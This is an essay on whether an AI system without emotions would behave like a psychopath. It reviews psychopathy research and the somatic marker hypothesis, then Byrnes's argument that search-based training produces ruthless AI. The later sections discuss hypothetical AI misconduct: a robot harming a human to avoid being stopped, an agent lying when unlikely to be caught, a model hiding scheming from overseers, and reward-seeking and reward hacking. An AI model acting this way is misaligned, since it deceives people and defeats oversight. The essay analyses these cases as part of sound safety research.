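If psychopaths had no emotions, this should show up in almost any test of emotion. A recent meta-analysis pooled 131 results from eight studies that each measured psychopathy with both a version of Hare's checklist and a questionnaire. The average correlation between total psychopathy scores and emotional responsiveness was -0.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.11 to 0.09. For Factor 1, which includes the items about lack of feeling, the average correlation was 0.02.

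These numbers are small and come from few studies. The researchers had 80 suitable studies but could obtain both kinds of psychopathy score for only eight. The tasks also varied. Some participants named the emotions on faces, some gambled, some tried to raise or lower their own reactions to pictures, and in one study they learned to expect something unpleasant. Several of these tasks are weak tests of feeling, since a person may correctly name the emotion on a frightened face and feel nothing. Results ranged from moderately positive to moderately negative, and the researchers did not regard the question as settled. They still think that psychopathy involves emotional impairments, though less reliably than the main theories assume.

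In a 2025 review, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, and three colleagues examined 66 studies of empathy. The studies covered 5,711 people assessed with versions of Hare's checklist, according to Palo Alto University's summary, *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* Of the 1,672 results, 89 per cent were not statistically significant. Larsen's team had wanted to calculate an average effect, but so many studies had left out statistics that they could only count how many results were significant.

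Counting results can mislead because small studies often miss small effects. Song and colleagues calculated that the typical study of theory of mind had only about a 22 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found. If research on empathy is similar, nearly four in five results would be non-significant even if psychopaths had a slight deficit. So 89 per cent is compatible with a slight deficit but very hard to reconcile with a total lack of empathy. Larsen's team also noticed that studies with greater statistical power, which should be better at detecting a real deficit, found one less often. They suspect that some positive results are false alarms from researchers who tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a significant result.

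Brain imaging hasn't found a clear signature of psychopathy either. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed 101 studies of a region that several theories hold responsible for the condition. Of 1,573 tests, 85 per cent found no significant relationship, and the significant results were scattered across the region. In this review, larger studies were slightly more likely to find a relationship, so there may be a weak effect. The paper also cites recent reviews that found the amygdala less consistently linked to psychopathy than researchers had thought, which is a problem for Blair's theory. Larsen, in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, complains that brain scans have nevertheless made the diagnosis seem like hard science.

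### The dispute over the diagnosis

In 2020 Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths found little support for the common beliefs that people with high checklist scores are exceptionally dangerous, that they cannot benefit from treatment, or that they have no conscience. Larsen goes further in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), writing that psychopaths are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders and do not reliably lack empathy or impulse control. He wants courts to stop using the diagnosis.

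Defenders of the checklist have mostly answered its critics on whether it predicts danger. In 2020, a group of experts led by David DeMatteo declared that the PCL-R could not be used in death-penalty cases to predict serious violence in prison. Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, including Hare, replied in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk* (2020) that the evidence did not justify so strong a statement. DeMatteo's group accepted some of their points and disputed others. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, which combines earlier reviews, also contradicts Larsen. It concludes that psychopathy is among the strongest predictors of dangerousness in the field of mental disorder, though the link was weaker for clinicians' ratings than for questionnaires.

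The critics and the defenders could both be partly right. People who have committed crimes are more likely than others to commit another, so a checklist that counts past offences could predict violence fairly well without identifying people who feel less. Prediction may be enough for a parole board, but the artificial psychopath argument depends on the claim that psychopaths behave badly because they lack a feeling. The defenders' figures on violence don't support that claim.

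Still, Larsen's claim that the common beliefs have never been corroborated is too sweeping. Psychopaths responded differently from other prisoners in several of the experiments above, and Song's correlation, though small, is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence fits a modest weakness that shows up mostly when psychopaths are occupied with something else or when nobody has asked them to consider another person.

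### What psychopaths keep

Psychopaths still want rewards, and in Blair's experiment bigger prizes influenced them just as they influenced everyone else. In Drayton's study, psychopathic prisoners' own point of view distracted them as much as it distracts other people. Psychopaths also respond to the thought of their own pain. Reviews have found no difference between psychopaths and other people in how much fear they report, despite psychopaths' weak bodily responses in the countdown experiments.

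Psychopaths can also be sad. PsyPost's *When made to feel sad, men with psychopathic traits shift their visual focus to anger* describes an experiment in which researchers put men into a sad mood and tracked where they looked. Those with more psychopathic traits looked away from sad faces and towards angry ones. The researchers think such men may manage their emotions in an unusual way rather than simply lacking them.

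Anger is the feeling in psychopaths that matters most for their victims. In one of his later proposals, Blair suggests that psychopaths are slow to stop doing something that is no longer rewarded, and that the frustration makes them aggressive. If so, psychopaths must want things, since they could not be frustrated otherwise. Hedrih (2025), in *Violent offenders more likely to perceive ambiguous faces as angry, study shows*, reports on a group of imprisoned German men who saw anger in ambiguous faces more readily than others did, especially if they were aggressive. They seemed to process fear normally. Only some of them scored high enough to count as psychopaths, so the finding may apply to violent men in general.

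Psychopaths show at most what happens when people with ordinary wants and tempers care less than usual about what they do to others, not what intelligence is like without affect. Someone could replace the premise with the narrower claim that wants are dangerous in anyone who is unmoved by other people's distress. That claim is plausible, and Blair's theory supports it, but it applies to a machine that feels nothing only if training gives the machine something that functions like wanting.

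The comparison is still useful for deciding how to test a machine, and some AI researchers have used these experiments as a guide to what not to build. Psychopaths do nearly as well as other people when asked what another person thinks or feels, so a chatbot's good answers to such questions are not very reassuring. A more informative test would give the chatbot a job in which it could hurt someone's interests, never mention that person's feelings, and check whether it takes those feelings into account.

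## Brain injury and the somatic marker hypothesis

Psychopathy seems to start early in life, so nobody can compare a psychopath with the person he would have been without it. Some neurological patients allow something close to that comparison. They lived ordinary lives until a tumour or an accident damaged the front of the brain, and people who had known them before could say what had changed.

### Elliot

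The patient who made this research famous is a man whom Antonio Damasio calls Elliot and scientific papers call E.V.R. At 35 he had surgery to remove a brain tumour. Before it, according to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), he had been prudent and responsible at home and at work. The surgery damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets.

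Elliot stayed intelligent and kept his wry sense of humour, but Time's *Glimpses of the Mind* reported that he had trouble keeping appointments and making decisions, and that he had lost much of his savings on bad investments. He did not seem to mind. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, add that he could not plan ahead and tended to pick unsuitable friends and business partners.

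Psychological tests found almost nothing wrong with him. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues report that his memory was intact, that he was not impulsive, and that he got a perfect score on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. In a 1991 study by Jeffrey Saver and Damasio, he solved social problems and ethical dilemmas presented in words about as well as the comparison group. He could evidently work out what a sensible or decent person would do, though he rarely managed to act sensibly himself.

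Dunn and colleagues compare Elliot's case with that of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. In 1848, an explosion drove an iron rod through Gage's frontal lobes. He survived with his intellect apparently unharmed, but he could no longer hold down a job, and he took financial risks he would once have avoided. Historians have questioned parts of Damasio's account of Gage, and Gage died long before brain scans existed, so Elliot's case is much better evidence.

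Researchers coined the word "pseudopsychopathy" for such patients, and Damasio's group at the University of Iowa preferred "acquired sociopathy". Both names exaggerate how closely these patients resemble psychopaths. Dunn and colleagues describe the syndrome as resembling a milder form of sociopathy. Elliot was irresponsible and emotionally flat, as many psychopaths are, but he harmed himself more than anyone else.

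### How a feeling could steer a choice

Damasio (1994), in *Descartes' Error*, suspected that Elliot made bad decisions because he had lost emotion, since his intellect was intact but his emotional responses were not. Elliot's case went against the advice Damasio recalls growing up with, that sound decisions come from a cool head. Damasio called his explanation the somatic marker hypothesis, from the Greek word for body. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) sets out the mechanism in detail.

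1. **Experience.** A woman goes into business with a charming man who never shows her the accounts. She loses her money and feels sick about it for weeks.
2. **Storage.** Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex records a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. It doesn't have to store the sick feeling itself, because the body can produce it again.
3. **Reactivation.** Years later another charming man proposes a partnership. As she recalls the relevant facts, the link sets off the old response. Her stomach may actually tighten, or her brain may produce the pattern of activity that a tight stomach would cause, without involving the stomach at all. Damasio calls these routes the "body loop" and the "as if" loop.
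4. **Pruning.** The response marks the partnership as bad. She drops it early and gives her attention to the options that remain, which she can now compare by ordinary reasoning.

She might notice the marker as a gut feeling, or it might bias her without her noticing. Damasio thinks markers aid reasoning rather than replace it. They reduce the options to a number that reasoning can handle and help keep the important ones in mind.

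Without markers, all the options look about equally good. The person has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and may ignore what past experience taught. Damasio says that patients with this damage often decide in this slow and error-prone way, and sometimes at random or on impulse. In *Descartes' Error* he describes a patient who spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each of two dates for his next appointment, then accepted at once when Damasio picked one. The patient's lack of emotion made this choice harder, but it may have kept him safe when he had earlier driven calmly to the laboratory over ice on which other drivers were braking in panic and skidding.

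The Iowa group first checked whether such patients had lost their bodily responses. Emotion makes people sweat slightly, which lets the skin conduct electricity better, and electrodes on the hand can measure the change. Damasio reports that healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain responded strongly to pictures of mutilated bodies and social disasters, and hardly at all to landscapes. Patients with ventromedial damage did not respond to the disturbing pictures. But they responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, so their sweat glands were working.

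### The four decks

The group still needed a test that Elliot would fail. Bechara and colleagues devised a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players receive $2,000 in play money and draw one card at a time from any of four decks, A to D. Every card wins something, but some cards also carry a penalty. Players know that they should try to make as much as possible. They don't know how the decks work or that the game ends after 100 cards. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the wins and losses card by card, and over ten cards they come to this:

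| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Total won | Total lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five small ones | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

The decks that pay more per card therefore lose $25 a card on average, and the others gain $25. A player who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 over the whole game, more than the starting loan, while one who drew only from C and D would more than double the loan.

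Bechara and colleagues compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had Elliot's kind of injury. The healthy players tried all the decks, were drawn to A and B at first, and gradually moved to C and D. The patients also tried all the decks, but then went back to A and B and stayed there. By Damasio's account, they lost their whole loan and had to borrow more. Nine patients with damage to other parts of the brain played as well as the healthy group. Elliot retook the test a month later, the day after that, and again six months later, but he never improved, although healthy players did with practice.

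Attraction to big wins or indifference to losses could explain this, as could a general disregard for the future. To tell these apart, the researchers reversed the game, so that the better decks charged large penalties at once and paid even larger rewards later. The patients now avoided the better decks. Bechara and colleagues concluded that immediate results governed the patients' choices, whether those results were good or bad, and called the problem "myopia" for the future. The patients weren't indifferent to losses either, because after a heavy penalty they avoided that deck for a while, as healthy players do, before returning to it.

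In 1996 the group also took skin measurements from seven patients and 12 healthy people. Both groups sweated when they won or lost money. After a while the healthy players also began to sweat in the few seconds before they drew a card, and they sweated more before drawing from a bad deck. The patients never sweated before drawing. This looked like a somatic marker warning the healthy players of a loss before it came.

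In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the group stopped ten healthy people and six patients at intervals during the game and asked what they thought was going on. The healthy players started to favour the good decks, and to sweat before choosing bad ones, before they could say which decks were which. On average they had a hunch by about the 50th card and a clear idea by about the 80th, though three of them never got a clear idea and still played well. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

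That last result matters most for the artificial psychopath argument, because it is the closest laboratory experiments have come to showing a person who knows better and is unmoved. But the patients were losing their own money, so their choices did not show a failure to care about anyone else.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. People often leave out things they are unsure of when asked an open question such as "tell me all you know about what is going on". Maia and McClelland ran the game with 40 students. Half answered the original questions, and their results matched the Iowa group's. The other half rated each deck, estimated what it would pay on average, and said which one they would choose if they had to stick with a single deck.

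With these questions, most players showed from the first interruption, after 20 cards, that they knew which decks were better. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could also justify the choice. If anything, the players' answers were better than their play. There was no stage at which sweating seemed to reflect something the player did not know, so it might have been a result of the player's knowledge and not a guide to it.

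Other work cast doubt on what the sweating meant. In the original game, the bad decks also have the largest swings between winning and losing. When Tomb and colleagues redesigned the game so that the good decks had the largest swings, people sweated more before choosing the good decks, but chose them anyway. The sweating may only reflect how much is at stake.

Maia and McClelland also proposed a different explanation for the patients' results, which was that they had trouble reversing a learned preference. Decks A and B look excellent at the start, and deck B pays $100 a card for eight or nine cards before its single loss of $1,250. To do well, players have to learn a preference and then reverse it. Patients with frontal damage find reversals hard even in very simple games, where they may correctly say that the rule has changed but keep responding as before. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah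 tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well. The patients then played about as well as everyone else.

I find this the most damaging result for the hypothesis, because a patient without somatic markers should do badly whatever order the cards come in. It also undermines the idea of myopia for the future. Each penalty arrives with the card that causes it, so even a player who thought only about the next card would do better to choose C or D.

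### Whether the body matters

If bodily signals steer decisions, people who cannot receive those signals should decide badly. Dunn and colleagues reviewed the attempts to test this. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nervous system from producing responses such as sweating, did better on the Iowa gambling task than healthy people. Patients whose spinal cords had been cut at the neck did no worse than healthy people. One patient with frontal damage failed the task even though his emotional reactions to pictures were normal. By the Iowa group's own count, about one in five healthy people also fail it, and presumably most of them manage their lives well enough.

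Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a person with a severed spinal cord still gets signals from the face and hormones, and that anyone might be using the "as if" loop, which doesn't need the body. Dunn and colleagues point out that this makes the hypothesis almost impossible to disprove, because no patient could lose every route at once. They conclude that the hypothesis is elegant but needs more evidence to remain tenable.

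The Iowa group (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues) replied to Maia and McClelland in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), saying that the hypothesis had never depended on players being ignorant of how the game worked. It claims that an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps people act on what they know, which would explain why patients who understood the game still lost. Reversal learning requires some signal to stop doing what used to work, and they argued that this signal is itself a somatic marker.

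Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions, and that damage to either impairs reversals. A stop signal could take that route without involving anything like a bodily feeling. They claimed that no evidence required the hypothesis, but not that they had refuted it.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of healthy people. Across 15 of them, the correlation between sweating before a choice and doing well on the task was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in performance. Across eight studies, the difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller (0.10), and the researchers thought journals had probably favoured positive results over negative ones. *Testing the somatic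 marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* found that people sweated more after losses in its first study and more after gains in its second. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* dismisses the hypothesis as a weakened revival of a nineteenth-century theory that emotional feelings come from changes in the body.

Little of the hypothesis is secure in its original form. It is doubtful that the body guides choice. It is well established that damage to this part of the brain can ruin a person's decisions while sparing their intelligence, and that some emotional responses are weaker in many of the same patients. Whether the weaker emotional responses cause the bad decisions is still open, so anyone who uses Elliot as proof that reason needs feeling is assuming the answer.

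### Injury in infancy

Elliot had 35 years to learn how to behave before his operation. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal injuries before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities but severe social problems, as children and as adults. One had a tumour removed at three months. The other, a woman, made no plans and could not keep the jobs others found for her. She never expressed guilt or remorse, showed little or no empathy, blamed other people for her troubles, and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs.

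This is much closer to psychopathy than anything in Elliot's history. Unlike Elliot, the two patients also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. Anderson and colleagues inferred that the early injury had kept them from learning moral rules, whereas patients injured as adults keep the rules they had already learned. Two people are a very small sample, and a child with a brain injury may have an unusual upbringing in other ways. But if the inference is right, people need something this region supplies to acquire moral knowledge, and perhaps also to use it.

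Language models fit neither half of that pattern. The argument assumes they have never had feelings, so they should resemble the patients injured in infancy. Yet they discuss moral problems fluently, as Elliot did. Models learned moral talk from text alone, which no child does, so those two patients' histories are weak evidence of what a model can learn. Elliot is the better comparison for anyone who fears that a model will give good answers but not act on them.

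Philosophers have also used patients like Elliot as evidence against internalism, because these patients seem to make correct moral judgments without being motivated to act on them. The cases are suggestive, but the tests asked Elliot to solve problems about imaginary people, and he could do that well without having any opinion about what he himself ought to do.

### A woman without fear, and psychopaths at cards

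The amygdala is central to Blair's theory of psychopathy, so a person without one offers a way to test it. A rare genetic disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in a woman known as S.M. She showed almost no fear when researchers took her to a snake shop and a haunted house and had her watch horror films. But she has other emotions, and she panicked when researchers had her breathe air rich in carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. Published accounts describe her as friendly and rather too trusting. People have threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and her lack of fear seems to have made her easier to victimise.

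Blair could fairly reply that the disease probably did its damage late in childhood, after the age at which he thinks children learn to dislike hurting others, and one patient cannot settle the matter. Still, S.M. lost most of her fear without becoming callous, so losing one emotion is not enough to make someone a psychopath. Simonovic and colleagues note that on the gambling task, patients with amygdala damage behave much like those with frontal damage, failing to develop the warning response and choosing badly.

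Psychopaths were slow to learn to avoid losing numbers in Blair's and Newman's experiments, so they might be expected to lose at this game too. Newman's group reported in 1999 that psychopathic prisoners played no worse than other prisoners, but Mitchell, Blair and colleagues reported in 2002 that psychopathic men chose worse and learned less as the game went on. Also in 2002, Jack van Honk and colleagues published "Defective somatic markers", a study of people with subclinical psychopathic traits, which the Iowa group cites in support of the hypothesis. If psychopaths do play badly, they share a weakness with Elliot, and it would be odd for people known for cold self-interest to have a weakness that costs them money.

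### The bad planner and the cold calculator

The artificial psychopath argument relies on the claim that moral motivation depends on affect. Patients like Elliot seem to be good evidence for this, because they keep their moral knowledge but lose some of their feeling, and their conduct deteriorates. But all of their conduct deteriorates, not only how they treat other people. Elliot neglected his own interests at least as badly as anyone else's, and Damasio's list of what such patients lose starts with money and social standing and ends with family and friends. If these cases show that people need affect to act on moral reasons, they are equally good evidence that people need it to act on selfish ones.

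A defender of the argument who cites these patients therefore can't ignore their trouble with ordinary decisions. The feared machine lacks feeling and pursues its goals efficiently, but the patients suggest that a human mind that loses feeling becomes worse at pursuing anything. They dither over scheduling appointments, trust the wrong partners, and return to a card deck they know is bad. The people in this research who most resemble Elliot may be addicts. Bechara (2003) writes in *Risky Business* that people dependent on drugs and patients with this brain damage both tend to deny or not notice that they have a problem, and both take the immediate reward at the risk of later harm.

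Elliot's kind of failure can still hurt people. The woman in Anderson's study endangered her baby through insensitivity, apparently without wanting anything from the child. A machine with the same defect would be dangerous in the way a negligent carer is. People would have to supervise it and keep it away from important jobs, but they wouldn't need to worry that it was secretly outwitting them.

The defender could say that machines are different because they plan well without feeling. Many do, including chess programs. But then the human evidence no longer supports the defender's argument about machines, and Nerantzi's difficulty returns: if something can replace emotion in a machine's planning, something might also replace it in restraining the machine.

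### Sutskever's patient

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a patient very like Elliot while discussing how to build better AI with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, podcast, November 2025). He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had taken away his emotions. The man was articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever wondered what this implied about the role of built-in emotions in making someone "a viable agent".

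Sutskever answered that emotions might work something like a value function. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps to produce a solution, and it learns nothing until that solution is graded. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that the move was a mistake. Similarly, a model that could detect after a thousand steps that an approach was hopeless could learn at once to avoid it. Sutskever suggested that evolution had hard-coded emotions into the human value function, and that their simplicity makes them useful in a very wide range of situations.

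This is close to Damasio's account of pruning, but better because it leaves out the role of the body, which cases of autonomic failure and spinal injury make doubtful. It keeps the plausible claim that an agent needs some quick estimate of what is worth pursuing. *Biomimetic Synthetic Somatic Markers in the Pixelverse* goes further and proposes giving AI artificial markers modelled on Damasio's, but it describes the gambling evidence without acknowledging that Maia and McClelland questioned it.

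Sutskever was speaking from memory, and his patient is more extreme than the ones in the research. Damasio's patients did not lose all emotion. They sweated when they lost money and avoided a deck that had just caused a loss. One sceptical commentary, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, retells the story of the patient and objects to premature simple theories of complicated things like human behaviour. Sutskever himself was tentative. When Patel asked whether a model might pick up something like a value function from its initial training on text, he said it could, but that this was not obvious. Later he said anything a developer can do with a value function can also be done without one, only more slowly.

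If he is right, an agent without these emotions is slower or less competent, and a substitute makes it more capable, but neither effect has much to do with whether it is kind. A value function estimates progress towards whatever the training rewards, and one that is excellent at chess contains nothing about the opponent's feelings. An engineer who copied human emotions only because they help with decisions would have no reason to copy the moral ones. The resulting machine would not have Elliot's indecision, but its treatment of other people would still depend entirely on what its training had rewarded.

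## Whether training would produce a ruthless agent

If a machine's treatment of people depends on what its training rewarded, anyone who expects it to act like a psychopath has to explain how training would produce that behavior. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, gives the fullest explanation. He attributes that behavior to the way an AI finds its actions, and his argument doesn't depend on whether the AI feels anything.

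### Searching and imitating

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. An AI that founded a company and ran it for years, or invented a new science, could not have done it by choosing actions at random. Byrnes thinks only two explanations of how it found the right actions work in practice.

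One is that the AI has an objective and searches for actions that achieve it. Byrnes calls this consequentialism, meaning a way of choosing actions, not the moral theory. A chess program does it by looking ahead, and reinforcement learning does it by repeating whatever scored well. Such a search will not avoid an action for being cruel or dishonest unless the objective penalizes cruelty or dishonesty. In an interview with Byrnes, *Doom Debates* podcast host Liron described a toy example by Jaan Tallinn. A robot on a grid has to move boxes to a finish line while a human holds a remote control with a stop button. The robot scores more if it rolls over the human, because the human can then no longer stop it.

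A harmless-sounding objective offers little protection. According to Byrnes, a strong search turns "it's good if the human is happy" into maximising the probability that the human is happy, which drugging people would achieve. Likewise, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He says that anyone who built such systems before language models became dominant will confirm that they are ruthless unless programmers make a deliberate effort to prevent it.

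He told Liron that "sociopath" is a useful intuition here, not a technical term. The robot on the grid has no grudge against the human and gets nothing out of hurting him, but its objective doesn't include him. Giving the robot feelings would help only if they changed what it was trying to achieve.

Byrnes's other explanation is that language models imitate people. A model writes what it predicts a person would write next, and the people it copies are mostly not ruthless, so the model isn't either. Byrnes thinks today's language models get almost all their ability this way. In his view, reinforcement learning adds little because it supplies so little information. The prediction stage corrects the model at every word, whereas reinforcement learning may give a single score for an attempt that lasted several minutes.

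Byrnes mentioned to Liron a paper that tried to measure the difference. When a model gets an answer right on the first try after reinforcement learning, the same model without that training usually gets it within a thousand tries. Picking out one try in a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since ten yes-or-no choices distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Getting to the right answer from a network of random numbers would take hundreds or thousands of bits. Byrnes admits that researchers outside the big companies may not know those companies' latest methods.

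He agrees that current chatbots are not sociopaths, but he expects superintelligence to be ruthless because he doubts that imitation can go far beyond what people already know. Either language models will remain imitators and someone will reach superintelligence by another method, or someone will find a way to push language models far past human data. He thinks both routes lead back to searching for results.

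To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a simulated world to explore and no new human writing. Humanity was in a similar position and invented science and industry. To do the same, the models would have to keep changing their own weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, and they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Their mistakes would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept whatever worked, this selection would, over the centuries, overwrite what they had learned from people, including how to be nice.

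### Results beyond human work

Byrnes published this in February 2026. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

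The Riemann proof shows that language models do more than rearrange what people have written. Byrnes had already allowed, in the interview with Liron, that a model on the verge of a new mathematical concept might come up with it, but he doubted that it could then work with the concept for months and build new ones on top of it. The proof goes well beyond anything he allowed for, but Claude did not work alone. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody has yet run a test like the sealed box.

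The proofs are poor evidence about ruthlessness because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, whether the prover is honest or ruthless. Byrnes is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips. To test his prediction, researchers need tasks in which lying or cheating could also succeed.

When a reader asked what might change his mind, he listed three results. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped imitation, trained a model by reinforcement learning starting from random weights, and got one that was not psychopathic. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning went so far that a model's written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language, and the model still behaved well. And he might be confused if trained models produced results that were astronomically unlikely without reinforcement learning, however cleverly researchers sampled answers from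 the model before that training. The mathematical proofs come closest to the third result, but they aren't conclusive, because a model that can check its proofs can discard thousands of failures, and such a search might succeed even if most of the model's ability came from imitation.

The year's results have weakened Byrnes's claim about the limits of language models more than his claim about ruthlessness. If reinforcement learning did take the models beyond human data, he would say that they will become ruthless later.

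### The critics' replies

Several readers who commented on Byrnes's essay pointed out that people also search for results, and built a civilisation that way, yet most people are not ruthless. Byrnes accepts the example and takes it as a sign that a solution probably exists. He thinks evolution gave the human brain an unusual reward function that makes people want to be kind to their friends and to be liked, and his research tries to work out how it does so. In people, it may well work through feeling. Byrnes is not sure that engineers could copy it, because it might depend on growing up in a human body among other people.

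One critic thought that no special mechanism was necessary to produce real affection. People read each other well, so someone who faked affection for his friends and exploited them whenever it was safe would do badly in the long run, and evolution therefore favoured real affection. Developers could apply the same pressure with better tools, since they can watch everything an AI does, rerun a situation many times and look at its internal workings. Byrnes answered that keeping up a front is easy, and that lying is emotionally tiring only for people who are not sociopaths. He added that evolution selected the reward function itself, while developers normally choose one and train on it. If they found scheming inside an AI and trained against what they saw, it might learn to hide its thoughts.

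Others doubted that imitation and search are the only possible methods. One reader observed that people constantly learn from events that surprise them, which is neither copying nor pursuing a goal. Another asked for the argument that there are only two methods, and Byrnes replied that if there were another plausible route to superintelligence, people would be working on it and he would have heard. His reply is a reason to expect no third method soon, but it doesn't show that every mixture of methods would produce a ruthless agent.

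The most practical reply came from a reader who argued that developers can keep training a model's character while it learns other things. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values, and a model that starts out decent might do the same. The reader put the chance that such a model would stay nice above 50 per cent. Liron, who shares most of Byrnes's fears, had also become a little less worried. Liron used to expect a capable agent to go to extremes over any task, even making a cup of coffee, but coding agents do their work and then wait for the next command. Byrnes replied that companies so far add only a little reinforcement learning to imitation and have learned to limit the damage.

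### What a lie is worth

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. An AI agent is selling a used van that has been in a crash, and a buyer asks whether it has ever been in one. Lying would gain the agent 10 points on its objective, and getting caught would lose it 50. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the expected value of lying is 10 − 50*p*. Suppose a second agent has the same objective but also loses 12 points for any lie, caught or not.

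| Chance of getting caught | Value of lying, first agent | Value of lying, second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −15 | −27 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −12 |
| 0.1 | +5 | −7 |
| 0 | +10 | −2 |

The first agent tells the truth to a buyer who is likely to have the van inspected and lies to one who isn't. The second tells both the truth, even if nobody could ever discover a lie.

The 12 points give a definition of moral motivation that doesn't mention feeling. An agent is morally motivated not to lie if recognising that a statement would be a lie counts against making it, whatever happens afterwards. In a person, what counts against lying may be a pang of guilt. In a machine, it could be any internal state that plays the same part. A follower of Hume can call that state a passion, as long as passions need not be felt. On this definition, a psychopath is someone for whom recognising that a statement would be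 a lie counts for almost nothing.

Moral motivation can be too weak. If the lie gained 13 points and nobody could detect it, the second agent would lie. The penalty also has to apply to deceiving people, not just to saying false things, or the agent will sell the van with a true but misleading answer.

Such a cost is hard to install by reward and penalty. If trainers catch half of all lies, neither agent lies, so both get the same score and training favours neither. They behave differently only when the chance of getting caught falls below 0.2. Then the first agent lies and the second does not, so the first scores higher on average and training favours it.

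### Perspective-taking and punishment

In the experiments, psychopathic offenders could take another person's point of view but seemed less inclined to do it unasked. This suggests that engineers might build an AI in which one part predicts how each possible action would affect the people involved, and the system always uses that prediction in deciding what to do. People do something like this when they decide not to tell a colleague that his last remark was stupid. Engineers could start from inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring what someone wants from how they act.

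With this addition, the van seller could not overlook the buyer who breaks down on a motorway. But noticing the buyer is not enough, since Yoshida and Man's agent saw its partner's hunger and still kept the food. The seller must also give the predicted harm enough weight to decide against lying. An agent that predicts reactions well would also know which buyers will believe it, so perspective-taking without that weight might make it a better liar.

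The other proposal is to make sure AI systems learn as effectively from punishment as from reward, since psychopaths were slow to learn which numbers lost them points. Some psychologists think the brain handles reward and punishment in separate systems, while reinforcement learning usually combines them in a single score. Developers might neglect punishment because it is easier to say what an AI should do than to list everything it shouldn't, or because they worry about punishing something that might suffer.

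An AI that could not learn from punishment would be dangerous. But one that learned from it perfectly could still behave like the first van seller, which takes the 50 points fully into account and lies when the risk is small. Blair's theory suggests a way around this. It holds that children learn not to hit because they find the victim's distress unpleasant. A child who learns this way can't escape the penalty by hitting when no one is watching, because the penalty comes from the act itself. Trainers who punish only the lies they detect can instead teach the AI to lie without being detected.

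### What reinforcement learning strengthens

Researchers have begun to measure which of the two van sellers a trained model resembles. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model considers what its grader, the process that scores its work, would reward and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

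Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that spun a boat in circles to collect points. The program hacked its reward but had no concept of a grader. A coding model that refrains from cheating because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward, although it has done nothing wrong. It is like the first van seller dealing with a careful buyer.

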